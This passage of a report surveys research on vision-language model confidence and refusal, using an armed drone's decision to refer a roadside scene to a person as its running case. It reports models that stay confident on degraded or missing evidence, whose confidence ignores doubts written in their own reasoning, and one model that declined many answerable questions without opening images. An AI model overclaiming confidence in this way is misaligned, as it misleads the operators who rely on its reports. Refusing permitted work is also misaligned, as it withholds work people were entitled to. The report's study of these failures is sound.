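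The error rate among answers above the threshold barely changed, at 9.4% with all the frames and 9.3% with six, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The next table, calculated from the published rates, breaks this down by type of question. Causal questions ask why or how something happened, temporal ones ask about the order of events, and descriptive ones ask what, who or where.

| Type (100 questions each) | Answered, all frames | Of those, wrong | Answered, six frames | Of those, wrong |
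|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 57 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Temporal | 53 | 9 | 40 | 3 |
| Descriptive | 81 | 6 | 81 | 11 |
| All | 191 | 18 | 161 | 15 |

The model gave about 70 wrong answers with all the frames and 80 with six. The threshold stopped 52 of the 70 and 65 of the 80. It also stopped 53 right answers with all the frames and 66 with six. A drone that lost frames in this way would have asked for help more often without making more silent errors, which is the proposed behavior.

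The descriptive questions are the exception. The model answered as many of them as before, and its errors rose from 6 to 11. Five extra errors could be chance, but the type of question may also matter. A question about the order of events may draw attention to gaps in a video, whereas a question about what someone is holding seems answerable from any frame that shows the person, even if the only clear view of the object is missing. "What is the man by the road doing with his hands?" could easily be a question of the second kind.

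Token probabilities fit Ortiz's conclusion better. In a separate run where the model had to answer with only a letter, the average probability of the chosen option was 87.1% with all the frames. With six frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell by 5.1 points but this probability fell by 1 point. With six frames from the second half, accuracy fell by 3.7 points and the probability did not fall. Stated confidence dropped about as much as accuracy in both conditions. Token probability had usually been the better signal for Ferdous's food photographs, so a developer cannot assume that either measure is better in general.

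One argument still favors Ortiz. A model can guess many answers from the wording of a question, as Asadi and colleagues showed by leaving out the pictures. Accuracy could therefore stay high after the relevant frames were removed, and confidence that matched this accuracy would not reflect what the model had seen. The experiment did not ask the same questions with no frames, which would have shown how much of the 72.6% came from guessing. It also tested only one old model, so it cannot settle the matter for current ones.

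### Pictures that get steadily worse

Damaging a picture in steps can show whether a model's confidence changes with its accuracy. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) added noise, blur or heavy compression to pictures at five levels of severity. They tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2023 or early 2024.

As the damage to the images increased, the models made more mistakes, but their confidence did not fall at the same pace. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly noticed the tag on a sheep's ear in a clean photograph and reported 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise, it again reported 95% confidence but answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep.

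The models did worst when they had to express doubt as a range. The researchers asked them to count objects, such as birds in a flock, and to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. Most of the time, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it. The models' best guesses were often fairly close, but the ranges around them were much too narrow.

GPT-4 Vision refused more of the blurred pictures than the other two models and was also the best calibrated. Refusals automatically account for part of that advantage, because the researchers left refused questions out of the scores. For a weapon, this scoring method is reasonable as long as each refusal leads to a referral.

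The models recognized blur as damage more readily than noise, and they sometimes mistook noisy pictures for paintings made of small dots. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' later finding that added noise generally made models less likely to decline to answer. The study's more than 3,700 answers come from only 78 questions, and the models are several generations old. It is better evidence that different kinds of damage have different effects than it is of how current models would behave.

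Ferdous's photographs show that a confidence signal can fail abruptly as one kind of image damage gets worse. In moderately dark pictures, Qwen2-VL-2B was right 92% of the time, and its token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92. In very dark pictures, accuracy was 22% and the AUROC was 0.62, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 photographs. A developer who had tested the drone only in moderate darkness would have missed this failure.

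Correcting the confidence scores afterward did not solve this. Ferdous tried a standard method that rescales all the scores by a factor chosen on undamaged pictures. It reduced calibration error in most conditions but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 in severe darkness. If the model gives nearly the same score to right and wrong answers, rescaling changes both in the same way.

### Evidence that is there but that the model cannot use

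These experiments made the picture worse, but a drone may also have a clear video that the model cannot interpret. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, created this situation by changing only the form of the answer options. They showed models a home video and asked what happened just before or after an action. In one version the four options were short descriptions, and in the other they were short sequences of frames. Some of the wrong sequences ran backward or in scrambled order.

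Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, was right 73.9% of the time with written options and 30% with video options, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then measured its uncertainty with a quantity called perplexity, calculated from the probabilities $p_i$ of the four options:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i\ln p_i\Bigr).$$

Perplexity is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 4 if it considers all four equally likely. Probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. If a model were close to guessing and its probabilities reflected this, its perplexity would be near 4. Gemini's perplexity stayed low and was almost the same for both kinds of option. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that also did little better than guessing on the video options, was less certain overall and became noticeably less certain when the options were videos.

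The task is hard for people too, who got 44% of a sample right. This does not excuse high confidence, because confidence should be low on a hard task. The comparison also shows that two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how they respond to their own limits, so a developer cannot infer this from accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues analyzed confidence only for these two models.

A smaller test in the same paper removed evidence from videos. The researchers cut out the moment when, for example, a shoe leaves someone's foot, then showed the model the missing frame and asked whether it had been in the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly said yes in 67% of these cases, and correctly said yes in 83% of the cases where the frame had been there. The test used only 20 videos, so the exact rates are uncertain. A drone would have the same kind of gap in its evidence if its camera missed the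 moment when a man put something down.

### Whether confidence depends on the model's own reasoning

A model could give a reasonable confidence score without examining how it reached its answer, by reporting how often it has learned it gets that type of question right. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, does this on questions about mathematical figures. The model first described the picture, then reasoned in writing, then answered and gave a confidence from 0 to 10.

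The researchers replaced the model's description of the picture, its written reasoning or its answer with a substantially different version, kept the rest, and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each confidence score. These probabilities hardly changed in about 40% of cases when the researchers replaced the description, and in 58% to 72% when they replaced the answer. Replacing the reasoning had a larger effect, with little change in only 18% to 23% of cases.

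Some of this insensitivity may be justified. The model could still see the picture, so it had reason to discount a bad description of it, and two different wrong answers deserve equally low confidence. The result of another test is harder to justify. The researchers blocked the model's access to more and more of its own description, reasoning and answer. Confidence fell slightly until they had blocked three-quarters of the text, then rose when they blocked all of it, even though the model had nothing left to assess and should have been less sure.

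They also looked at places where the model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck". In 78.5% of these cases, its confidence in the answer changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and overall it did not tend to fall. An operator reading the drone's written reasoning might therefore see doubts that the confidence figure did not reflect. Training a model to report better calibrated confidence can make this mismatch worse, as it did in one trained version of Qwen3-VL-4B.

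Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, argue more generally that confidence is a separate signal from the answer. By deliberately attacking the picture, they changed the confidence a great deal without changing a word of the answer. With unaltered pictures, typical AUROCs in their four open models ranged from 0.72 to 0.83, depending on the model and the test. Those figures come from measurements inside the models, such as token probabilities, and the questions were simpler than EarthRecord's. A confidence signal can therefore rank answers fairly well on ordinary pictures without being closely tied to the answer.

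### Data that are complete but wrong

EarthRecord includes two tests of how current models respond to poor evidence, and the results differ sharply. Twelve of its questions covered periods with too few clear satellite images to support any answer, and each model attempted each question three times. GPT-6 Astra declined to answer all 36 times, Claude Opus 5.5 declined 35 times, and Gemini 3 Flash declined 5 times. Ten of the twelve models declined at least 30 times.

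These results are much better than those of the 2025 models on Madhusudhan and colleagues' altered questions, but the gap was also easier to find, since a program can count the clear images in a period. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, but it also declined 39% of the time on answerable questions about what was on the ground, usually without opening an image. Claude Opus 5.5 consistently gave the right answer to nearly half of the questions that GPT-6 Astra always declined.

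In the other test, Zhang and colleagues left the data complete but altered the measurements from one satellite, usually by up to 20% from 2018 onward. Nothing on the ground had changed, and comparing the measurements with another satellite's for the same place would have revealed every alteration. In 200 cases, a model had answered the original question correctly all three times. After the alteration, the model gave at least one wrong answer in 107 of them. When the researchers instead removed a few clear images at random, this happened in only 8 of 66 cases, so ordinary variation between attempts explains little of the effect.

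Average confidence was 0.86 on the original questions and 0.79 in the wrong answers that followed the alteration. Confidence did not fall in almost half of the comparisons. Of 228 wrong answers, only 8 came with a report that identified the instrument as the cause, and 117 came with reports that did not mention the sensors. One report included a second satellite's finding of no significant decline, but the model still answered that vegetation had declined.

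The models had tools to compare feeds that contradicted each other, the kind of conflict Ramos wanted a system to flag, but they mostly did not use them. Comparing feeds also took time. On a question about plant cover near Cairo, GPT-6 Astra used only the altered satellite feed and answered incorrectly after a minute and a half. DeepSeek Flash compared five sources, discarded the altered data and answered correctly, but took 20 minutes.

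The problem this test found is fairly simple to fix, because the prompt did not tell the models to cross-check the feeds and a separate program could compare them automatically. The test is still the best available evidence on how current models' confidence responds to bad data. The improvements of 2026 are clearest in ranking answers to ordinary questions and in refusing to answer when data are obviously missing. If cloud hid the road, a drone with one of the better models would have a fair chance of asking for help. But if its thermal camera had drifted so that a cold pipe looked recently handled, no data would appear to be missing, and a confidence threshold would probably let many of the model's mistakes through.

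## Other warning signals, and training models to decline

Developers can get a warning without asking a model how sure it is. They can run it several times, remove the image, read its internal activity or vary its weights. They can also train it to report its confidence more accurately or to decline more often. Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 80 billion parameters, partly because several of these methods need access to a model's inner workings. A manufacturer that puts a model on a drone would normally have that access.

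### Disagreement among repeated answers

Counting how often repeated answers agree is difficult when the model answers in its own words. Suppose a drone's model describes the man at the roadside ten times. It writes "planting a bomb" four times, "burying explosives" three times, "bandaging a leg" twice and "clearing a drain" once. The most common wording appears in only four of the ten answers, but seven have the same meaning.

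Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, describe how it works. The software samples several answers with some randomness. A second language model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The software then estimates the probability $p_k$ of each group and calculates

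$$\text{semantic entropy}=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.3 if they all differ in meaning. In the example, groups of seven, two and one give 0.80, whereas treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.28. The drone would refer the scene to a person if the result exceeded a threshold.

In September 2026, Seifi and colleagues compared this method with others that need no extra training, using twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of questions about pictures. In the table, cost is relative to answering once. Coverage is the largest share of questions a system could answer while getting at most 20% of those answers wrong.

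| Signal | Cost | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, one sentence | AUROC, long answers | AUROC, all | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 28% |
| Model judges its own answer | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 45% |
| Token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 22% |
| Token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 36% |
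| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 46% |

Semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71 but took eleven times as much compute. Showing the model its own answer and reading the probability it gave to "true" did equally well with much less compute. Kernel language entropy did slightly better. It uses the same ten answers as semantic entropy but measures how closely they agree instead of sorting them into strict groups.

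The best method depended on the length of the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models repeated themselves so often that ten answers fell into only about two groups, which left little disagreement to measure. On short answers, token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, worked almost as well as the best method, but only at the right temperature.

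Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw scores before the standard formula turns them into probabilities. If the scores for "hiding", "injured" and "planting a bomb" are 0, 1 and 2, "planting a bomb" gets a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, a common setting for generating answers, the scores become 0, 10 and 20, and the probability rises to 99.995%. A developer who uses a low temperature could therefore lose a usable warning, even though the setting has nothing to do with the picture.

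Seifi and colleagues also tried a simple rule that used token entropy for short answers and the model's judgment of its own answer for longer ones. It matched the best AUROC, took twice as much computation as answering once, and raised coverage to 48% with at most one in five answers wrong. But they conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment. The models were right 61% of the time, so a perfect signal would have let them answer about three-quarters of the questions within the same error limit. A weapon would need a far stricter limit than one wrong answer in five.

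Comparing repeated answers also fails to catch errors that the model makes every time. One variant slightly changes the picture and the wording of the question between runs, so that an answer that depends on an incidental detail, such as a shadow, may change. Its average AUROC was also 0.71, no better than ordinary semantic entropy.

### What the picture adds to the answer

To check for mirages, a developer can also ask the same question with a black picture. If the drone's model gives "planting a bomb" a probability of 67% with the real frame and 66% with a black one, the answer came almost entirely from the question.

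Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, trained a small separate network to predict whether a vision-language model's answer will be right. They left the model unchanged and recorded its internal activity just before it started to answer, once with the real picture and once with a black one. The network learns from this activity, and its confidence score needs the black picture only during training.

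For questions that the model answers correctly, the network incurs a penalty during training unless its confidence is clearly higher with the real picture, $c_{\text{real}}$, than with the black one, $c_{\text{black}}$:

$$\text{penalty}=\max\bigl(0,\;\gamma-(c_{\text{real}}-c_{\text{black}})\bigr).$$

If the required margin $\gamma$ is 0.2, confidences of 0.80 and 0.75 give a penalty of 0.15, while 0.80 and 0.50 give none. After training, the drone would need to run the model only once, with the real picture.

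Averaged over five open models, the score had an AUROC of 0.79 and a calibration error of 0.07, both the best among eight methods, including some in which a model assesses its own answers. The network was trained on one collection of questions and tested on questions from that collection and six others, including medical images and financial charts. But 41% of the test questions came from the training collection, and another 30% only tested whether models report objects that are not there. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how well the score works on very different tasks.

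An answer can also depend heavily on the picture and still be wrong. A shadow that looks like a wire might raise the probability the model gives to a bomb from 30% to 97%. Comparing its answers with and without the picture would show that the model had used the picture, but not that it had mistaken a shadow for a wire.

### Signs of failure in internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a list $h$ by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

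$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot h+b))}.$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labeled examples, then test the probe on others.

*Mirage Probes* (June 2026) tests whether such a probe can recognize answers that did not depend on the picture, even though the model was given one. The researchers asked two open models medical and college-level questions, with and without the picture. They labeled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and normal if the model, without the picture, said it could not answer. They also reworded each question and paired a mirage-like answer with a normal answer to another version of the same question, to keep the probe from simply learning which topics produce mirages.

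After training on these pairs, the simple probe classified 72% of answers correctly for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that read only the words of the answers scored 65% and 52%. The internal activity therefore held a little information that the wording did not. On a larger unpaired set, the word-based classifier did better than the simple probe, with 76% and 73% correct against 71% and 59%.

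A probe that used the difference in activity with and without the picture did much better, at 92% and 77%. The labels came from comparing the same two runs, which makes this result less surprising. They are also an indirect measure, since an answer that does not depend on the picture can still be right.

He and Chen found that internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions, even though their model answered most of the unanswerable ones. This makes their finding stronger evidence of a warning sign that doesn't show in the model's answers.

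Hasanov and colleagues tested whether such signs carry over to new tasks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly declined a question than when it correctly answered one. The questions came from a collection they had altered by swapping pictures, asking about absent objects, adding false premises or removing the correct answer option. On these questions, the best single feature separated correct refusals from correct answers almost perfectly.

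The features performed less consistently on other tests. They were worst at detecting when the correct answer was missing from the options, although the original questions had included such cases. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the features using only unanswerable questions that the model had already declined, so the features may reflect a decision to decline more than an unspoken recognition that something is wrong.

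Hasanov and colleagues then strengthened the features linked to declining and weakened those linked to answering. The table shows the share of MM-UPD question pairs in which LLaVA 1.6, an older model, answered the solvable version correctly and declined the unsolvable one.

| Problem with the question | Unchanged model | Threshold on stated confidence | Semantic entropy | Best threshold method | Adjusted features |
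|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right option missing | 24.6% | 25.7% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 30.2% |
| Options do not fit | 37.2% | 39.7% | 42.3% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| Picture does not fit | 53.4% | 54.7% | 52.4% | 54.9% | 57.6% |

Adjusting the features beat stated confidence by 3 to 6 points in every case, but it beat all the threshold methods only when the picture did not fit. In a separate test of another model on text questions, adjusting features found in math problems raised a combined score for answering and declining from 71% to 78% on other math problems. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the score fell from 61% to 60%.

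A model can therefore contain signs of failure that don't appear in its answer, but a sign that helps detect one kind of failure may not help much with another.

### Models whose weights are uncertain

Ordinary training gives each of a model's weights, the numbers it learns, a single value. But many slightly different sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well. Their answers should mostly agree on familiar scenes and may differ on unfamiliar ones, such as the farmer with a strange rod. The amount of disagreement is therefore a possible measure of what the model has not learned. Pooling several separately trained models relies on the same idea.

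Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, used a training method that learns an average and a spread for every weight. To answer a question, the software draws 64 sets of weights and runs the model with each. It picks the answer with the highest average probability $\mu$, then subtracts the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that answer's probability across the runs:

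$$\text{confidence}=\mu-\sigma.$$

Suppose "planting a bomb" has an average probability of 90% in two scenes, with a standard deviation across runs of 2 points in the first and 25 in the second. Subtracting the standard deviation gives a confidence of 88% for the first scene and 65% for the second. With a threshold of 80%, only the second scene is referred, because its probability varies more between runs.

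With ordinary training and answer probability as the confidence score, the largest model tested could answer 32% of questions about photographs while getting 1% of those answers wrong. Uncertain weights raised this to 37%. With an error limit of 0.5%, the share of questions it could answer rose from 22% to 28%. Accuracy was almost the same, so the gain came from better confidence scores. The study did not compare the method with stated confidence, because its models can only choose from fixed lists of answers.

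A perfect signal would have allowed about 79% coverage, so most of the possible gain has not been achieved. The researchers chose each threshold on the test questions themselves, which makes methods easy to compare, but a threshold fixed beforehand might not keep errors to 1%. They found results for error rates below 0.5% too noisy to report. Even a 0.5% error rate is five times what would be acceptable for a weapon if a wrong strike were a thousand times as bad as a referral.

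Running a model 64 times would also be difficult on a drone. Using only the average weights takes a single run. This raised coverage at a 1% error rate to 35% on the photograph questions but lowered it from 41% to 31% on a test of visual reasoning.

### Rewarding separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

A model can misread a picture, or read it correctly and draw the wrong conclusion, and a single confidence figure does not distinguish the two. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, published a training method in April 2026 that does. The model describes the picture, reasons and answers, and it gives one confidence figure for the description, $a$, and another for the reasoning, $b$. The software combines them as

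$$c=\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

which stays close to the lower figure. If the drone's model is 20% confident that it saw the man's hands correctly and 90% confident in its reasoning, the combined confidence is 33%. A plain average would be 55%.

The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earn a high reward. The model earns a point for a right answer and loses the squared gap between its combined confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 90% confidence costs 0.81 points, and one with 30% confidence costs 0.09. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average cost is

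$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2,$$

which is lowest when $c=p$. Accurate confidence therefore earns the highest reward.

The model's confidence in its description needs a separate training target, but nobody had labeled which descriptions were correct. Xiao and colleagues instead used a score that estimates correctness. A description scores highly if hiding 80% of the picture greatly changes the probabilities of its words and the model spread its probability over few alternative words. On 1,500 descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro judged, the score separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75, which makes it a useful but imperfect substitute for labels.

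The next table gives averages over thirteen tests for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. The middle row shows the strongest competing method, which rewards a single confidence score.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.421 |
| Single confidence figure | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.167 |
| Separate figures | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.098 |

Most of the rise in accuracy occurred whichever method was used, so the separate figures contributed little to it. Asking for two figures without a target for the description also brought almost no gain over asking for one.

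The test most relevant to a drone with a failed camera removed the pictures from a set of math questions. Before training, the model's average confidence was 0.93 with the pictures and 0.70 without them. After training, it was 0.83 with them and 0.22 without. A rule that blocked answers with confidence below 0.5 would have let through a typical answer given without a picture before training, but would have blocked one afterward.

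### Whether the trained confidence depends on the description

Yang and colleagues examined the same training method in September 2026 and found a weakness that these figures do not reveal. The confidence of the trained version of the larger Qwen3-VL-8B depended very little on what it had written about the picture, even though its average calibration error on their ten tests fell from 0.402 to 0.081.

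In their substitution test, they might change only the description, from "a man wrapping a bandage" to "a man burying a wire", and compare how the model spreads its probability over the confidence scores in each case. They measure the difference from 0 (identical spreads) to 1 (no overlap) and treat anything up to 0.1 as hardly any change.

Calibration training made confidence less sensitive to the description, especially in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the share of cases in which confidence hardly changed rose from about 40% to 82–90%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 64–73% to 70–79%.

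Some of this increase may come from how Yang and colleagues measured it. The trained model gives one confidence figure for its description and another for its reasoning, and they averaged the change in both. A new description could rightly change only the first figure, and the average would then show half that change.

The masking test does not have this problem. Before training, blocking the 8-billion-parameter model's access to everything it had written lowered its average confidence by 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, the same block raised average confidence by 0.018, with increases on nine of the ten tests.

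An average could hide larger changes in opposite directions if good work raised confidence and bad work lowered it. Yang and colleagues checked this by giving the models correct text and text with one planted error, such as a wrong color in the description. The trained 8-billion-parameter model was more confident in the correct versions by only 0.065 on average, down from 0.084 before training, and errors in the description affected confidence least.

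These findings are compatible with the gains Xiao and colleagues report. The trained model's confidence fell sharply when the picture was missing, and it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77. This confidence seems to depend more on the picture and the question than on the model's account of them. It may simply reflect how often the model gets that type of question right.

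Such a signal would still be useful to a drone, because it could flag kinds of scene that are usually hard. It would be much worse at flagging an easy-looking scene in which the model had written "wire" for a bandage. The learned success rates might also be wrong in a new country. The study covers small models and mostly mathematical questions, so larger models may depend more on what they write.

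### Training on pictures that do not fit

Ahmed and colleagues proposed a method they call support completion, which teaches models to decline by adding cases that ordinary training leaves out. Each training question appears with four pictures: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. With the right picture, the model learns to give the usual answer. With the others, it learns to say that the picture is blank or does not show what the question is about. Before this stage, the researchers train the projector to match questions with their pictures.

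Across ten open models, this cut the rate of mirages on black or wrong pictures from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table shows averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Picture and mistake | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black picture, mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong picture of a different kind, mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong picture of the same kind, mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right picture, wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

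Suppose a drone receives 1,000 frames, 10 of them from another drone over a similar road. At these rates, the retrained model would be fooled by two or three of the 10 instead of about four, but it would decline about 147 of the 990 good frames instead of 26. The training helps much more when the camera is dead, although a simple program can detect that too.

The rate of wrongful refusals also depended on chance. Four training runs that differed only in their random starting point wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of the right pictures. One run of another model declined 44%, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Developers can reduce wrongful refusals after training by lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal. In one run, this cut them from 29% to 10%, while mirages rose from 6% to 10%.

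The models learned behavior specific to the kinds of picture they trained on. A model that trained on right and black pictures declined every black picture but still produced mirages for 92% of the wrong ones. Training on unanswerable questions about the right pictures raised the mirage rate on black and wrong pictures from 45% in the original model to 77%.

The training carried over to new subjects. When the researchers left one of ten subject areas out of training and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% of a model trained on all ten. On a separate benchmark, the mirage rate fell from 38% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. As the researchers blurred the right picture, the retrained model's refusal rate rose from 29% to 63%. This is encouraging for a drone flying at dusk, but it does not show that the model declined the questions it would have got wrong.

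A separate detector can stop as many mirages as retraining. Ahmed and colleagues used an existing program that scores how well a picture matches a text, and blocked the model's answer when the score was low. With this detector, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mirage rate of 6%, the same as a retrained version, and slightly fewer wrongful refusals. Retraining can also improve the model's answers, which a detector cannot do. When given the right picture, the retrained model answered 45% of questions correctly, compared with 38% for the original model with the detector.

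### Keeping the right answers

A change in overall accuracy can hide how many right answers a model lost during training, because the same training may also correct some of its old mistakes. In November 2026, Zhang counted losses and corrections separately in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*. Zhang started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that had already been trained on the task.

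Zhang's own method, ReFrain, uses a simple probe that reads the raw scores the model gives to possible first tokens of its answer and estimates whether the question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Zhang sets the threshold on a separate group of images so that ReFrain rejects none of the model's right answers on those images, or at most a number equal to 0.5% of the answerable questions.

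The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Training with an added picture–text matching signal | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary training to decline | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
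| ReFrain's probe at its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

The model trained with a matching signal lost 62 answers, although its overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Zhang also tried replacing the probe with Khanmohammadi and colleagues' blank-picture score. With the 0.5% limit, the system then declined at most 67% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 74% when it used the probe.

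On a new set of 912 answerable and 816 unanswerable questions, neither version of ReFrain lost any right answers. The version with the 0.5% limit declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, and ordinary training to decline reached 71%. Ordinary training also lost only 4 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones, so its heavy losses on the first test may not be typical.

Limiting the number of correct answers lost suits an assistant whose users would notice if it stopped answering questions it used to get right. In a weapon, withholding a correct answer causes a needless referral, but answering an unanswerable question could lead to a wrong strike. Moving the probe from the threshold that allowed no losses to its default threshold would have prevented about 1,530 unsupported answers and caused 298 needless referrals.

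A drone would encounter a smaller share of unanswerable scenes, so it would gain less for each needless referral. But suppose every unsupported answer led to a wrong strike, and a wrong strike was a thousand times as bad as a referral. At the same rates, the default threshold would then be better if more than about one scene in 5,700 was unanswerable.

Those rates may not hold for the scenes that matter most. Zhang's questions were unanswerable because the right option was missing, the options did not fit the question, or the picture did not fit the question. But a picture of a kneeling man with his hands out of sight fits the question "What is he doing?", and "planting a bomb" is a sensible option. There is no obvious reason a probe that has learned to detect mismatches would flag this case.

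## Military studies and the effect of an enemy who deceives

### A map of the conditions in which a system fails

The US military was funding research on self-assessment before vision-language models came into wide use. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a program called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). According to DARPA's *CAML*, learning systems do well in conditions like those they were trained in but cannot communicate how fully their training covers a task or how likely they are to succeed. The program aimed to give a system a usable description of its own abilities and the situations in which they apply. The intended uses listed by the Pentagon's testing office in DOT&E's *CAML* (2023) include planning missions and deciding how much autonomy to give a machine.

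For the roadside drone, this would mean deferring some decisions to a person before takeoff. A commander who learned that the drone often misjudges people at dusk could keep it on the ground that evening or send it out unarmed. Neither choice depends on a radio link that the enemy might jam.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes an example that the defense company BAE Systems built with CAML funding. The researchers studied a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, which had to maneuver around anything within 8 meters. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second program learned to describe each image as a mixture of conditions, chosen to help predict how well the network would perform.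 For a new image, this program works out the mixture and estimates the network's performance.

To track how the network reaches its answer, the program also sorts similar patterns of internal activity into groups, which Planer and Sierchio call strategies. If a picture is dark but the network's activity matches a strategy that normally appears only for sunlit pictures, the network is probably handling the picture wrongly. This check could catch some confident errors, because it does not use the network's own confidence.

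The program correctly identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected performance. Its performance estimates fell within the expected range 80% of the time with a coarse summary of the conditions, and 99% of the time with all the detail it had learned. But Planer and Sierchio measured the network's competence on its training images, and networks usually do better on those than on new ones. The program was also slow to intervene, suggesting an alternative only when it estimated the chance of failure at above 99%. By contrast, a weapon with a confidence threshold of 99.9% would request input once the chance of error passed 0.1%.

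A map like this covers only the conditions that someone told the simulator to produce, so it has no entry for glare if nobody thought of it. The program can flag an image that differs enough from the training images, but that check has the limits that Fang and colleagues proved for detectors of unfamiliar scenes. Planer and Sierchio also name only conditions of weather and light. A man tying a tourniquet in good light would fall under "sunny", where the map shows good performance.

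The map also gives similar scores to all scenes in similar conditions. Suppose the drone misreads 5% of 800 daylight scenes and 30% of 200 dusk scenes. Referring every dusk scene would remove 60 errors, but 140 of the 200 referrals would be needless. The other 40 errors are in daylight scenes, and the map's scores are too similar to identify which ones.

DARPA now lists the program as complete and no longer maintains its description, which does not mention any weapon that uses the results. Planer and Sierchio planned to extend their method to swarms of drones. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) calls knowing which conditions change a system's performance a first step toward robustness, and the BAE example seems to have achieved that much.

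Other warning systems detect particular dangers. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes software that detects passing civilians and the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an engagement when it finds them. This helps when the danger is visible and of a kind the software is designed to detect, but a farmer clearing a drain, for example, displays no symbol.

### Pooling the answers of several models

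Designers can run several models on the same picture and treat disagreement among them as the warning, so they don't have to list conditions. *SCoOP* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, March 2026) describes a method for doing this. The US Military Academy, where Bastian works, supported the research.

Each model answers a multiple-choice question several times. The share of its answers that go to each option gives its probabilities $p_k$, and the entropy $H_k$ of those probabilities measures how much its answers vary. The software then averages the models' probabilities, giving more weight to models that vary less:

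$$p_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{1/H_k}{\sum_j 1/H_j}.$$

The entropy of the pooled probabilities is the system's uncertainty.

Suppose one model answers "planting a bomb" nine times out of ten and "injured" once, while two others each answer "injured" six times and "planting a bomb" four times. The first model has an entropy of 0.33 and the others 0.67, so the first gets about half the weight when the answers are pooled. The pooled answer is "planting a bomb" at 65%, although two of the three models answered "injured" more often. But the pooled entropy is 0.65, about twice that of the first model alone. If scenes with an entropy above 0.5 are referred to a person, this scene would be referred using the pooled answers but not using the first model alone.

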